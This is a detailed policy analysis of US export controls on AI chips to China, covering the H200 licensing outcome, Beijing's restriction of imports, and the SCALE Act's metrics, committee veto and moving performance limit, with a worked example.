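When Trump made the decision, Huawei's best chip was the Ascend 910C. Published figures for its speed range from about 750 to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

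| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 to 12,800 | 3,200 | 784 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 |
| Ceiling in the January rule | 21,000 | 6,500 | none |

For a Chinese company that already had H20s, the H200's main advantage was in training. Its memory is only 20 percent faster than the H20's, so a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters would take 14.6 milliseconds per token for a single user, compared with 17.5 on the H20. Training depends much more on processing speed, and one H200 can do as much arithmetic as six or seven H20s.

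The H200 has about 25 to 30 percent more processing power than the 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. That lead is much smaller than that of Nvidia's newest chips, but well above the 10 percent margin that Moolenaar later put in his bill. A chip right at BIS's ceilings would have at least 60 percent more processing power than the 910C and twice its memory bandwidth. BIS had again set two fixed limits, with no schedule for revising them.

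### Two other ideas in Congress

Four days before Trump's announcement, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Chips Act. For 30 months, it would require the Commerce Department to deny licences for any chip more powerful than those China could already buy, which in practice meant a limit at about the level of the H20. After that, the department could loosen the limit if it briefed Congress a month beforehand. The bill would also cover Russia, Iran and North Korea.

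A freeze is simple, and it restricts an administration inclined to trade chips for concessions. But fixed limits become outdated as chips improve, and this one would be outdated from the start. Huawei's 910C already has five times the H20's processing power. The H20 still has 25 percent more memory bandwidth, but at the growth rate that Epoch AI estimates for Chinese chips, Huawei would catch up in about a year. For the last 18 months of the freeze, American companies could then sell China only chips with less processing power and memory bandwidth than Huawei's.

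The GAIN AI Act, from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would tie chip sales to China to American demand instead of setting a performance limit. Before selling an advanced chip to China or another country under an American arms embargo, a company would have to certify that it had given American customers the first chance to buy it, had no backlog of American orders, and was not offering the foreign buyer better terms. The act would therefore come close to a ban during a chip shortage but permit almost any sale during a glut. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported it, and Nvidia opposed it. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

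BIS then included a similar requirement in the January rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called that kind of certification unworkable, yet by May 2026 the US government had approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies. Either the association exaggerated, or BIS accepted looser evidence than the rule appears to require.

### The case for selling

The argument for selling China good but not the best chips rests on the habits of software developers. Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. Moving a large project to Huawei's rival platform takes months of engineering, and the result may be slower and less reliable. As long as Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, few have a reason to switch. Huawei's software then has fewer users to find its faults and write tools for it.

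Lost sales also hurt Huawei, because a chip company pays for its next design with revenue from the last one, and its manufacturers learn to reduce defects as they make more chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, has argued that older American chips could take market share from Huawei without giving China the best technology.

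Nvidia also argued, in a statement to Congress in December 2026, that restrictions on American suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale", according to Global Times' *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the subject, but the argument matches what Huang has said for years. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported.

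This argument also persuades people outside Nvidia. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so building the rival it fears. A Chinese company that has lost access to Nvidia's chips once, and may lose it again, has good reason to pay for the move to Huawei, and may never switch back. On this view, most of the harm from export controls will come in later years, when Huawei is selling a mature product around the world.

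### The case against selling

Critics reply that the Chinese government decides how much Nvidia hardware its companies may buy, and that it wants a domestic chip industry whatever Washington offers. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, argues in the subtitle of *US-China* (2026) that you can't addict someone who has their own lab. He writes that Huang and others fail to grasp Xi's "demonstrated intent" to make China less dependent on the world, and that they wilfully ignore Xi's successes so far. A week later, Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of protecting loopholes for China to exploit while claiming to want to win the AI race.

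China's policies support the point about intent. China set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips, and Mueller himself cites a third fund of $47 billion, launched in May 2024. Beijing can also supply Huawei with customers by decree. In November 2025, a month before Trump approved the H200, China began requiring state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, according to the French think tank Institut Montaigne. Facilities less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign components. Beijing also extended nationwide a Shanghai policy requiring 50 percent domestic sourcing. So Huawei already had a protected home market that American sales could not take away.

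The second part of the critics' case comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls and estimates that Huawei produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power. At that scale, Huawei can sell every good chip it makes, so an imported H200 would add to China's computing power instead of displacing a Huawei chip. Chinese laboratories could then use the H200 to train models that compete with American ones.

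Scissors and the Council on Foreign Relations reach the same conclusion using arguments that are somewhat in tension. The more China has replaced American technology, the less it gains from an H200, but if it is further behind, it needs the chips more and a supplier might have more leverage. Both arguments can hold if China is determined to become self-sufficient and is still short of AI chips. Beijing would then use imports as a temporary supplement, buying just enough American hardware to cover the shortage and keeping the rest of the market for Huawei.

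The two sides disagree about whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips, which matters because US chip sales can hold Huawei back only if it needs the customers it would lose. The two sides also disagree about whether Beijing would let Chinese companies become dependent on US chips.

### What Beijing did

China had answered the second question for the H20 before the H200 was for sale. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it, and in September they told the largest technology companies to stop buying the AI chips Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, just as Washington imposed its licence requirement. In the quarter that ended in October, when Washington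 was again allowing sales, it sold about $50 million. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Beijing responded to the H200 in much the same way. Sacks was one of the main defenders of the sales, but by 13 January 2026, the day BIS posted its rule, he was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

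Almost no chips shipped for the next seven months. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In mid-July an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. The first substantial deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips.

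Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance to stay off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run so many chips. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there by November, in a report AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

| Stage | Number of H200s |
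|---|---|
| American licences, if ten companies each had the reported maximum of 100,000 | 1 million |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered to each of several large internet companies | about 10,000 |

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have the processing power of about four million H20s. If Beijing changed its mind, it could add all of that to China's computing capacity within months, without further approval from Washington unless BIS revoked the licences.

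Beijing's approvals were selective. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reported that Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prioritise Chinese processors for inference. DeepSeek had reportedly struggled to train models on Huawei's chips, so China was buying American chips where its own were weakest and reserving the rest of the demand for its own industry. The critics had predicted this outcome, in which the United States supplies computing power but gets little of the dependence it wanted in return.

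### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue it reported. In the quarter to April 2025, H20 sales had made up about 12 percent of data centre revenue.

At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s, and the chips in storage would be worth $18 billion. Unless "several" companies means about eight, 80,000 is more than the reported deliveries to the mainland, so Nvidia may have booked sales of some chips that were still in Hong Kong.

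On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia while Huang was briefly absent as chief executive, said without explaining why that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's chair, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). With so many unsold chips already in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little commercial reason to send more.

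### Which side the evidence favours

The January 2026 policy did not make China dependent on American chips, because Beijing would not allow that dependence. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Emily Harding of CSIS said that some American policymakers felt misled by the claim that sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

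Beijing's refusal still gives supporters some evidence, because the Chinese government would have no need to keep H200s out if they posed no threat to Huawei. It suggests that Sacks and Huang were right that Chinese companies would buy American chips if allowed, but wrong to assume that Beijing would allow it. Mueller could add that Beijing might have accepted imports more readily if Washington had never cut them off. That is possible, and no one can test it now, but the 2014 fund suggests that the controls sped up a policy China already had.

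There is good evidence that Chinese companies want Nvidia's products. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial Chinese market at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is almost fifteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in the October quarter.

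These prices also suggest that Huawei lacks chips rather than customers. If it had a surplus of adequate chips, Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay triple for a server based on a 2024 design. The shortage supports the Council on Foreign Relations' view that imports mostly add to China's computing power. The prices do not settle the matter entirely, because part of the premium surely reflects the quality of Nvidia's software, which is the supporters' point. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argued in August that the H200 had arrived too late because Chinese-made chips already dominated the market. That claim fits Beijing's goals better than it fits the prices buyers were paying two months later.

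The critics' forecast about computing power has only partly come true. A few tens of thousands of H200s are about 1 percent of the 4.6 million AI chips that Harithas counted in China at the end of 2025, though each is more powerful than the average. China obtained far more American computing power through other routes. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The H200s in Hong Kong would need at most 1 gigawatt, including the rest of the servers and the cooling. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate is rough because it comes partly from gaps between Taiwanese and Chinese trade statistics, which also cover ordinary servers. But even half that amount would be many times what China received under licence.

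On 16 November 2026 BIS prohibited Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they are not allowed to buy, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Until then, Beijing could turn away H200s without doing much harm to its leading AI companies, because they had access to better chips in Southeast Asia. Now that these companies can rent less, they will push more strongly for imports, and Beijing's choice between protecting Huawei and supplying its AI developers will become harder.

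Moolenaar's proposal was partly meant to keep Chinese customers for American companies, but Beijing's response to the H200 casts doubt on whether it would. Beijing turned away most of the H200s on offer, even though they were about 25 to 30 percent faster than Huawei's best chip. It has even less reason to admit a chip that is only 10 percent better, although a weaker chip would also threaten Huawei less. The 3 million graphics cards are closer to what a moving limit would allow, so whether Beijing admits them will be a better test than the H200 was.

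## April 2026: what the SCALE Act would have the government measure and publish

John Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act on 15 April 2026 and was at first its only sponsor. By then, American companies had been able to apply for H200 licences under the new policy for three months, but almost none of the chips had reached China. The House sent the bill to the Committee on Foreign Affairs, which handles export controls, and to the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. Moolenaar's own committee, the House Select Committee on China, can investigate and recommend but cannot send bills to the floor. When it announced the bill on 21 April, it promised "a predictable, enforceable system" built on regular assessments of what adversaries can make.

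### Seven aims

The bill starts with a statement of policy. Statements like this rarely bind anyone, but officials and judges may use them to interpret the rest of a law. The text of the bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists seven aims:

- lead the world in spreading AI hardware and software;
- keep adversaries reliant on American and allied supply chains;
- use export promotion and export controls together for these purposes;
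- have allies apply the same restrictions, so that their companies do not "backfill", or make the sales that American companies give up;
- hold back adversaries' own hardware industries, partly by "crowding out their domestic markets" with American chips;
- give companies stability through a repeatable yearly process; and
- stop any adversary from approaching parity with America's total AI hardware, whether by making chips, importing them or using someone else's.

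The fifth aim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. Crowding out Huawei would require selling enough chips to fill much of the Chinese market, yet officials would have to refuse most sales once adversaries' hardware passed 5 percent of the American total. That ceiling is also far stricter than the last aim requires, since parity would be 100 percent. The rest of the bill gives allied governments no role and no reason to follow the American limit.

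### What Commerce would publish

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence would have to publish "objective performance metrics" for adversaries' AI hardware. The metrics would have to cover how good each adversary-made chip is, how much of their own demand adversaries can meet, and how much AI hardware they have in total. Anything too sensitive to publish would go in a classified annex to the House Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees and the Senate Banking and Intelligence committees, but not to Moolenaar's select committee.

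The bill does not make clear how much the public would learn, because "metric" can mean either a type of measurement or the measured value. Commerce could announce that it will judge Chinese chips by TPP and give the scores only to Congress, or it could also publish the scores and its estimate of all the computing power in China. The second interpretation is more plausible, since a list of measurement types would hardly need a classified annex. But the bill also allows Commerce to "add, modify, or remove" metrics, which makes sense only for types of measurement, so an administration could use that wording to justify publishing very little. The bill requires the government to publish the metrics only once, although the trade publication MeriTalk reported that it would have to "regularly publish" metrics showing how advanced China's hardware is.

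The bill makes three metrics compulsory: total processing power, interconnect bandwidth and "memory capacity bandwidth". The last is not a standard quantity, because capacity, the amount of data a chip's memory holds, is separate from bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 has 76 percent more memory capacity than the H100 (141 gigabytes against 80) but only 43 percent more bandwidth. The committee's press release names memory capacity, but Moolenaar had asked for memory bandwidth in August 2025, and BIS used bandwidth in its January rule. Bandwidth is also the better guide to inference speed, as the H20 showed. Commerce could avoid the ambiguity by measuring both, since it may add to the compulsory list when it first sets the metrics.

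"Total processing power" is presumably the total processing performance (TPP) in existing rules, a term the bill uses correctly in a later subsection. The list no longer includes performance density, which Moolenaar had also wanted in August.

### The report to Congress

Most of the detail would go to the same four committees in a report, due within 90 days of each update to the metrics. The bill does not require Commerce to publish it. For each metric, officials would have to estimate:

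- the AI hardware installed in each country of concern (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any others added later), quarter by quarter, with adversaries' own designs separate from imports;
- the hardware that companies from those countries own or control elsewhere, divided by the designer's home country;
- the hardware elsewhere that belongs to someone else but that those companies can legally use over a network; and
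- the sum of all three, as a percentage of the AI hardware in the United States.

The report would also compare the best adversary-designed chip with the state of the art, even if a foreign factory made it or only a few exist.

A regular count would be useful, since the figures that BIS and the Council on Foreign Relations used for Huawei's 2025 output differed fourfold. But the bill does not require officials to give a margin of error or say how confident they are. In his August letter, Moolenaar had asked for medium or high confidence.

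The government would have to calculate the percentage separately for each metric, producing at least three percentages that could differ widely. A thousand H20s have the processing power of 150 H200s, the memory bandwidth of 833 and the interconnect bandwidth of 1,000. A national total for interconnect bandwidth means little, because a chip in Beijing does not use those links to exchange data with one in Shenzhen. Processing power is the most natural basis for a national total. On that kind of measure, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent, which would put China at a fifth of the American total.

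Commerce already has some of the data, but every percentage in the report would still be one estimate divided by another. Companies applying to export AI chips must state the total TPP of each item, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Commerce would have to rely on the intelligence agencies for data on production inside China. The American stock could also be difficult to measure, because companies don't need a licence to sell chips to American buyers and the bill would not make them report those sales.

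### Who and what would count

The bill defines AI hardware as products covered by the existing control entries 3A090 and 4A090, plus related entries ending in ".z". The Bureau of Industry and Security created the ".z" entries in October 2023 for products that meet the AI thresholds but that it lists under other entries, for example because they contain encryption.

Using the existing entries saves Commerce from writing a new definition, but they include some products that are hard to measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* shows that entry 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. This memory has no processing power to measure, and Commerce would have to avoid counting it again once a manufacturer had built it into a chip.

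The treatment of the H20 matters more. That chip falls just outside entry 3A090, which BIS left unchanged when it stopped H20 exports in 2025, so the bill, read literally, leaves the H20 out of both the count and the moving limit. By Harithas's count, H20s and similar chips made up about two-fifths of China's AI chips at the end of 2025. Commerce could fix this by designating the H20 as AI hardware, which the bill allows but does not require.

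A chip would count as China's own production only if a factory in mainland China made it and an "entity of concern" (broadly, a company or body with ties to a country of concern) designed it. Chinese designs made elsewhere would not count. This exclusion could matter a great deal because Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Any of those chips now in China would add to the country's total hardware without raising the limit on American exports. That is reasonable, since the limit is meant to match what China can make.

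The bill does not settle whether a chip counts in setting the limit when a Chinese factory makes the processor but the memory is imported. This matters in practice because South Korean companies lead the market for high-bandwidth memory. If the whole product has to be Chinese, a chip with South Korean memory would not count. If only the processor has to be, South Korean memory could raise the limit on the memory bandwidth of chips that American companies may sell to China.

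"Entity of concern" covers any company based in a country of concern or controlled by its government, and any company in which people or businesses from those countries own more than 10 percent. An American start-up would qualify if a Chinese citizen living in California owned 15 percent of it, and the chips it used in California would count as adversary hardware. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access uses a narrower test based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

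The list of countries would be harder to expand. The Secretary of State could add a country only if it was under a US arms embargo on 1 January 2026, as Belarus was. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates would not qualify, no matter how many chips Chinese companies used there.

Rented chips are probably the hardest to count. The report must include hardware that is "legally available" to Chinese companies, whether or not they use it. If a data centre in Malaysia had 50,000 H200s and accepted any customer, Commerce might have counted all 50,000 before November 2026. Under the new BIS rule, a data centre needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s), so its count could drop to 760. Even the legal position before November is disputed, since Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". The bill also counts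 network use as "remote access" only if the Secretary of Commerce decides that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, so a Secretary could keep the total low by making few such decisions.

### The timetable and the drafting errors

If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, its deadlines would have been as follows.

| Step | Rule | Date | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
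| Metrics | within 180 days | 30 June 2027 | the public, with a classified annex for four committees |
| First report | within 90 days of an update to the metrics | 28 September 2027, if the first publication counts as an update | the four committees |
| First export limit | within 365 days | 1 January 2028 | not specified |
| Earliest change to the metrics | 24 months after the first report | 28 September 2029, if the report was on time | the four committees, 90 days beforehand |

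Commerce must reset the limit every year using the report's findings. But the report is due only after Commerce updates the metrics, and the bill sets no schedule for updates. If Commerce never updated them, it could base each new limit on the first report, and the limit would stop changing. However, the statement of policy describes a process that "annually assesses" adversaries' production, which would support the argument that Commerce must produce a new report each year.

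The bill's timing can also be read as circular, because Commerce may not change the metrics until 24 months after the first report, but the first report is due only after the metrics have been updated. The two rules are compatible if "update" means taking new measurements and "change" means choosing different metrics, which is probably what Moolenaar intended. The first two yearly limits would then use the original metrics, even if chip designers found a way to exploit them.

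Two of the bill's cross-references are wrong. Commerce would have to explain how any change of metrics would affect the export limits "established under subsection (d)", but subsection (c) establishes them. Applicants for licences under the limit in "subsection (d)(1)" would have to certify, among other things, that their sales will not delay American orders, much as the January rule already requires. But subsection (d)(1) contains a notice requirement and no limit, so read literally, the certifications would apply to no licences. A court would probably correct such an obvious error, and Congress could fix it with a short amendment.

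### A single committee's veto

The rules for changing the metrics pose the more serious legal problem. Commerce would have to give the four committees 90 days' notice and a detailed justification. If either the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee objected in writing that the change would undermine the purposes of the act, Commerce could not modify or remove the metric. Neither committee could block a new metric this way.

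Moolenaar presumably wanted this veto because an administration that hoped to sell more chips could otherwise drop whichever metric blocked the sales. Without the memory metric, for example, a chip like the H20 would look worse than Huawei's best. But the Supreme Court ruled against this kind of veto more than forty years ago.

The case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either house of Congress overturn such decisions, and in December 1975 the House overturned the suspensions for Chadha and five others. It held no debate or recorded vote, and members had no printed copy of the resolution.

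The justices ruled for Chadha, seven to two. Six of them held that the House had in effect legislated, because its vote altered "the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside Congress. The Constitution requires both houses to pass legislation and send it to the president to sign or veto. Congress had given the decision to the Attorney General and could take that power back only by passing another law.

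The SCALE Act's veto fails the same test. The metrics determine which chips a company may sell, so a committee that blocked a change would alter exporters' rights and the Secretary's powers. The full House, the Senate and the president would have no say. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* lists committee action among the forms of control that the ruling ended. In 1991 the Supreme Court also struck down a veto over Washington's airports held by a board of nine members of Congress.

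The best defence would be to treat the objection as only a delay. Two appeals courts have allowed a congressional official to pause government contracts while reviewing a complaint. Those judges relied on the pause being short and on the executive branch being able to override it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). A committee's objection under the SCALE Act would have no time limit, and Commerce could not override it.

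A court that struck down the veto would probably leave the rest of the law in place. The Secretary could then remove a metric after 90 days' notice with nobody able to object, which is the opposite of what Moolenaar wanted. Congress could prevent this with a clause ending the power to change metrics if the veto is struck down, but the bill doesn't have one.

A court would not enforce the committee's objection while *Chadha* stands. Some scholars think the Supreme Court decided that case wrongly. Postell (2026), a political scientist at Hillsdale College, argues that the justices should reverse it if they will not revive the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much of its power Congress can hand to the executive branch.

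An unenforceable veto can still have some influence. Congress enacted nearly 1,000 more such vetoes between the 1983 ruling and the end of 2013, according to one survey that the Congressional Research Service cites. Agencies often cooperate with the committees that control their budgets. The two committees in the SCALE Act write export control law but do not set BIS's budget, so the bureau would have less reason to give way.

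Congress has lawful ways to do something similar. The 90-day notice is legal, and Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the change, which would go to the president like any other bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act, another chip export bill, would let Congress block exports this way, according to Congress.wiki's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. But a president who supported the change could veto the resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress would have more control if metrics could change only with its approval, because the old ones would stay in place by default. But it might be too busy to approve even sensible updates.

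### Who would use the published figures

If Commerce published its measurements, Nvidia and AMD could estimate the next limit before officials set it, and could start designing chips to fit. Nvidia has designed chips to fit every limit since 2022, and BIS treated them as loopholes. Under the SCALE Act, a chip just below the limit would be the intended outcome. Companies and outside researchers could also check the government's figures against their own, although the bill gives exporters no formal way to challenge a mistake.

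Allied governments could use the same figures to set limits for their own companies without depending on secret American intelligence. South Korea, for instance, might want Commerce's estimate of how much of the memory in Chinese chips is Chinese. But much of that detail would be in the report to Congress, which allies would not automatically receive.

Beijing would learn little if the US published the speed of a Huawei chip, because Huawei and its customers already know it. Production figures are more sensitive. They would show Chinese officials how much American intelligence knows about China's factories, and a sudden improvement in accuracy could help those officials find the source. The figures would also show what American intelligence had missed, such as smuggled chips.

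Commerce could put production figures in the classified annex, but the export limit would still reveal some of that information, because a chip counts towards the limit only if it could meet a quarter of adversaries' yearly demand. If Commerce set the limit at 13,200 TPP, Chinese officials could divide by 1.1 and get 12,000, which is about the score of Huawei's Ascend 910C. They would then know that American intelligence believed enough 910Cs were being produced to meet that threshold. Commerce could make this inference less reliable by setting the limit below the maximum of 110 percent of the chip's score, but exporters would then find the limit harder to predict.

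## How the Act's moving limit would be calculated

Section 3(c) of the bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, amounts to a procedure that the Commerce Department would run at least once a year:

1. Estimate how much AI hardware all entities of concern want to buy in a year, and how many of each Chinese chip the factories make.
2. Keep only the chips in "sustained serial production" whose output could meet at least 25 percent of that demand. This is the production test, and prototypes and demonstration batches fail it.
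3. Take the most capable chip that remains and multiply its performance by 1.10. The limit may not be higher than the result.
4. Compare the new limit with the old one. It may not fall unless the Secretary of Commerce tells the four committees in writing that a cut is needed to address "a specific and identified national security threat".
5. Refuse every application to export a chip above the limit, or to rent one to an entity of concern over a network. If no Chinese chip passed the production test, refuse every application for any chip.
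6. For a chip within the limit, work out what the sale would do to adversaries' total AI hardware. If it would take them above 5 percent of the American total, apply a presumption of denial. This is the aggregate test.

Passing all six steps would not entitle an exporter to a licence. Under section 4, nothing in the act directs Commerce to approve a sale or loosen an existing control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still judge the application under its own policies, which presume denial for China unless the chip qualifies for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule. The House Select Committee on China described the ceiling correctly when it wrote that "exports are permitted only up to 110 percent" of Chinese performance, but BIS would still decide whether to permit any exports below that ceiling.

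The multiplier of 1.10 is also a maximum, so a Secretary could comply by setting the first limit at 100 percent of the Chinese chip's performance, or at 50 percent. The act would therefore restrain an administration that wants to allow more sales but put almost no constraint on one that wants to allow fewer. Nvidia could design a chip to fit the limit exactly and still never get a licence for it.

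### An invented example

Suppose entities of concern want 1 million AI chips a year. Chinese factories make 300,000 of chip A, which scores 1,000 on a performance measure, and 100,000 of chip B, which scores 1,500. Chip A could meet 30 percent of demand and chip B only 10 percent, so chip B does not count and the limit is 1,100.

The bill allows chips with up to 110 percent of A's performance, which is 10 percent more than A. MeriTalk incorrectly reported that American companies could sell chips "up to 110% more powerful" than those adversaries make at scale, which would put the limit at 2,100.

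| | Chip A's share of demand | Chip B's share of demand | Highest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 10% | 1,100 |
| Output of B rises to 260,000 | 30% | 26% | 1,650 |
| Demand then doubles to 2 million | 15% | 13% | none: Commerce refuses everything |

The volume requirement would prevent Chinese companies from raising the limit by building only a few advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a commentary published two days before Moolenaar introduced the bill, argued for tying exports to Chinese chips and, for this reason, ignoring "one-off high-performance prototypes". Under the bill, Chinese companies would have to make a better chip in bulk to raise the limit, and by then they would need American chips less.

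But a single cut-off makes the limit jump. When B's output goes from 240,000 to 260,000, the limit rises by half. Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed by a factor of four, so Commerce could easily misjudge whether a chip's output is above the cut-off.

The last row of the table is harder to defend. Chinese factories are making 560,000 chips, more than at the start, and American companies lose the whole Chinese market just when buyers there have the greatest shortage of chips. Someone whose main concern is China's AI capability may welcome that, since refusing to sell does the most harm when buyers have no alternative. But it is hard to reconcile with the bill's aim of crowding Chinese chipmakers out of their own market.

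The production test also applies to each chip separately. If five Chinese companies each made a chip that met 20 percent of demand, China would need no imports, yet no chip would pass and Commerce would have to refuse everything. The same could happen when factories switch from chip A to the newer chip B over a year. If each met 20 percent of demand at the time of the assessment, neither would pass, and there would be no chip to set the limit even though Chinese chips had improved.

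### What counts as demand

The bill does not define "demand," although every share in the example depends on it. Counting chips is the simplest method. If Commerce counted computing power instead, and the million chips that buyers want had an average score of 1,500, A's output would meet only 20 percent of demand at the start (300 million points out of 1.5 billion). A would fail the test and Commerce would refuse all sales, whereas counting chips gives a limit of 1,100.

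The calculation also depends on whether demand includes orders for chips that the buyers cannot get. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026, according to AI Frontiers. Some of those orders were probably inflated, as orders tend to be in a shortage, but counting even half of them would make the 25 percent mark much harder to reach. The bill's broad definition of an entity of concern would have the same effect, because it adds the demand of many firms and data centres outside China.

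Commerce would have to take these figures from its latest report to Congress. The bill requires that report to cover the quantity and quality of Chinese production, and the metrics must compare adversaries' combined output with their demand. Neither provision clearly requires Commerce to report each chip's output as a share of demand, which is the figure used in the production test.

### The aggregate test

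A chip that passes the individual limit can still fail because of how much hardware China already has. Suppose the American total is 100 billion points of performance and the adversaries' total is 4.8 billion. The adversaries can then add 200 million points before reaching 5 percent of the American total, which is equivalent to about 182,000 chips scoring 1,100 each. If the individual limit rose to 1,650, they would reach 5 percent after adding only about 121,000 of the best exportable chips.

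China's own factories would use up that room even without imports. At the output assumed at the start of the example, A and B add 0.45 units a year, which takes the adversaries' total to 5.25 if nobody retires old chips. The amount American companies could sell the following year would then depend on how fast the United States had been building data centres.

| American total a year later | 5 percent of it | Adversaries' total before imports | Room for imports |
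|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.25 | none |
| 150 | 7.5 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| 300 | 15.0 | 5.25 | 9.75 |

The last row has some historical support. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that American computing power has grown about threefold a year. At that pace, the aggregate test would leave room for almost 9 million chips scoring 1,100, nine times the yearly demand in the example. The test would then barely constrain an adversary that started just under 5 percent, though one that started far above 5 percent could remain shut out for years.

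Commerce would apply the test to every metric. If adversaries had 4.8 percent of the American total by processing power but 6 percent by memory bandwidth, the natural reading is that the presumption of denial would apply. But the presumption covers a licence that "would cause" the total to exceed 5 percent, so an exporter could argue that if the total is already at 6 percent, another sale would not cause it to exceed the limit. Commerce or a court would be unlikely to accept that argument, because the test would then stop applying once adversaries had passed the limit.

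The two totals also cover different territory. The American total includes only hardware in the United States, so it excludes an American company's data centre in Malaysia. If Chinese customers can legally rent that data centre's chips, those chips count toward the adversaries' total. A chip in Virginia that a Chinese company can legally rent could count toward both totals.

The SCALE Act keeps a cap on total computing power and makes it tighter than the one Moolenaar proposed earlier. His August 2025 letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed 10 percent and counted the chips that China makes and those it buys. The bill sets the figure at 5 percent and adds rented hardware and the stocks of at least four more countries. It would require a lead of 20 to 1, where AI Frontiers had recommended 8 or 9 to 1. Some readers missed this cap. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen,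 Not All Compute is Created Equal* welcomed the Act for having "shifted away" from Moolenaar's cap and called the new target narrower and easier to observe.

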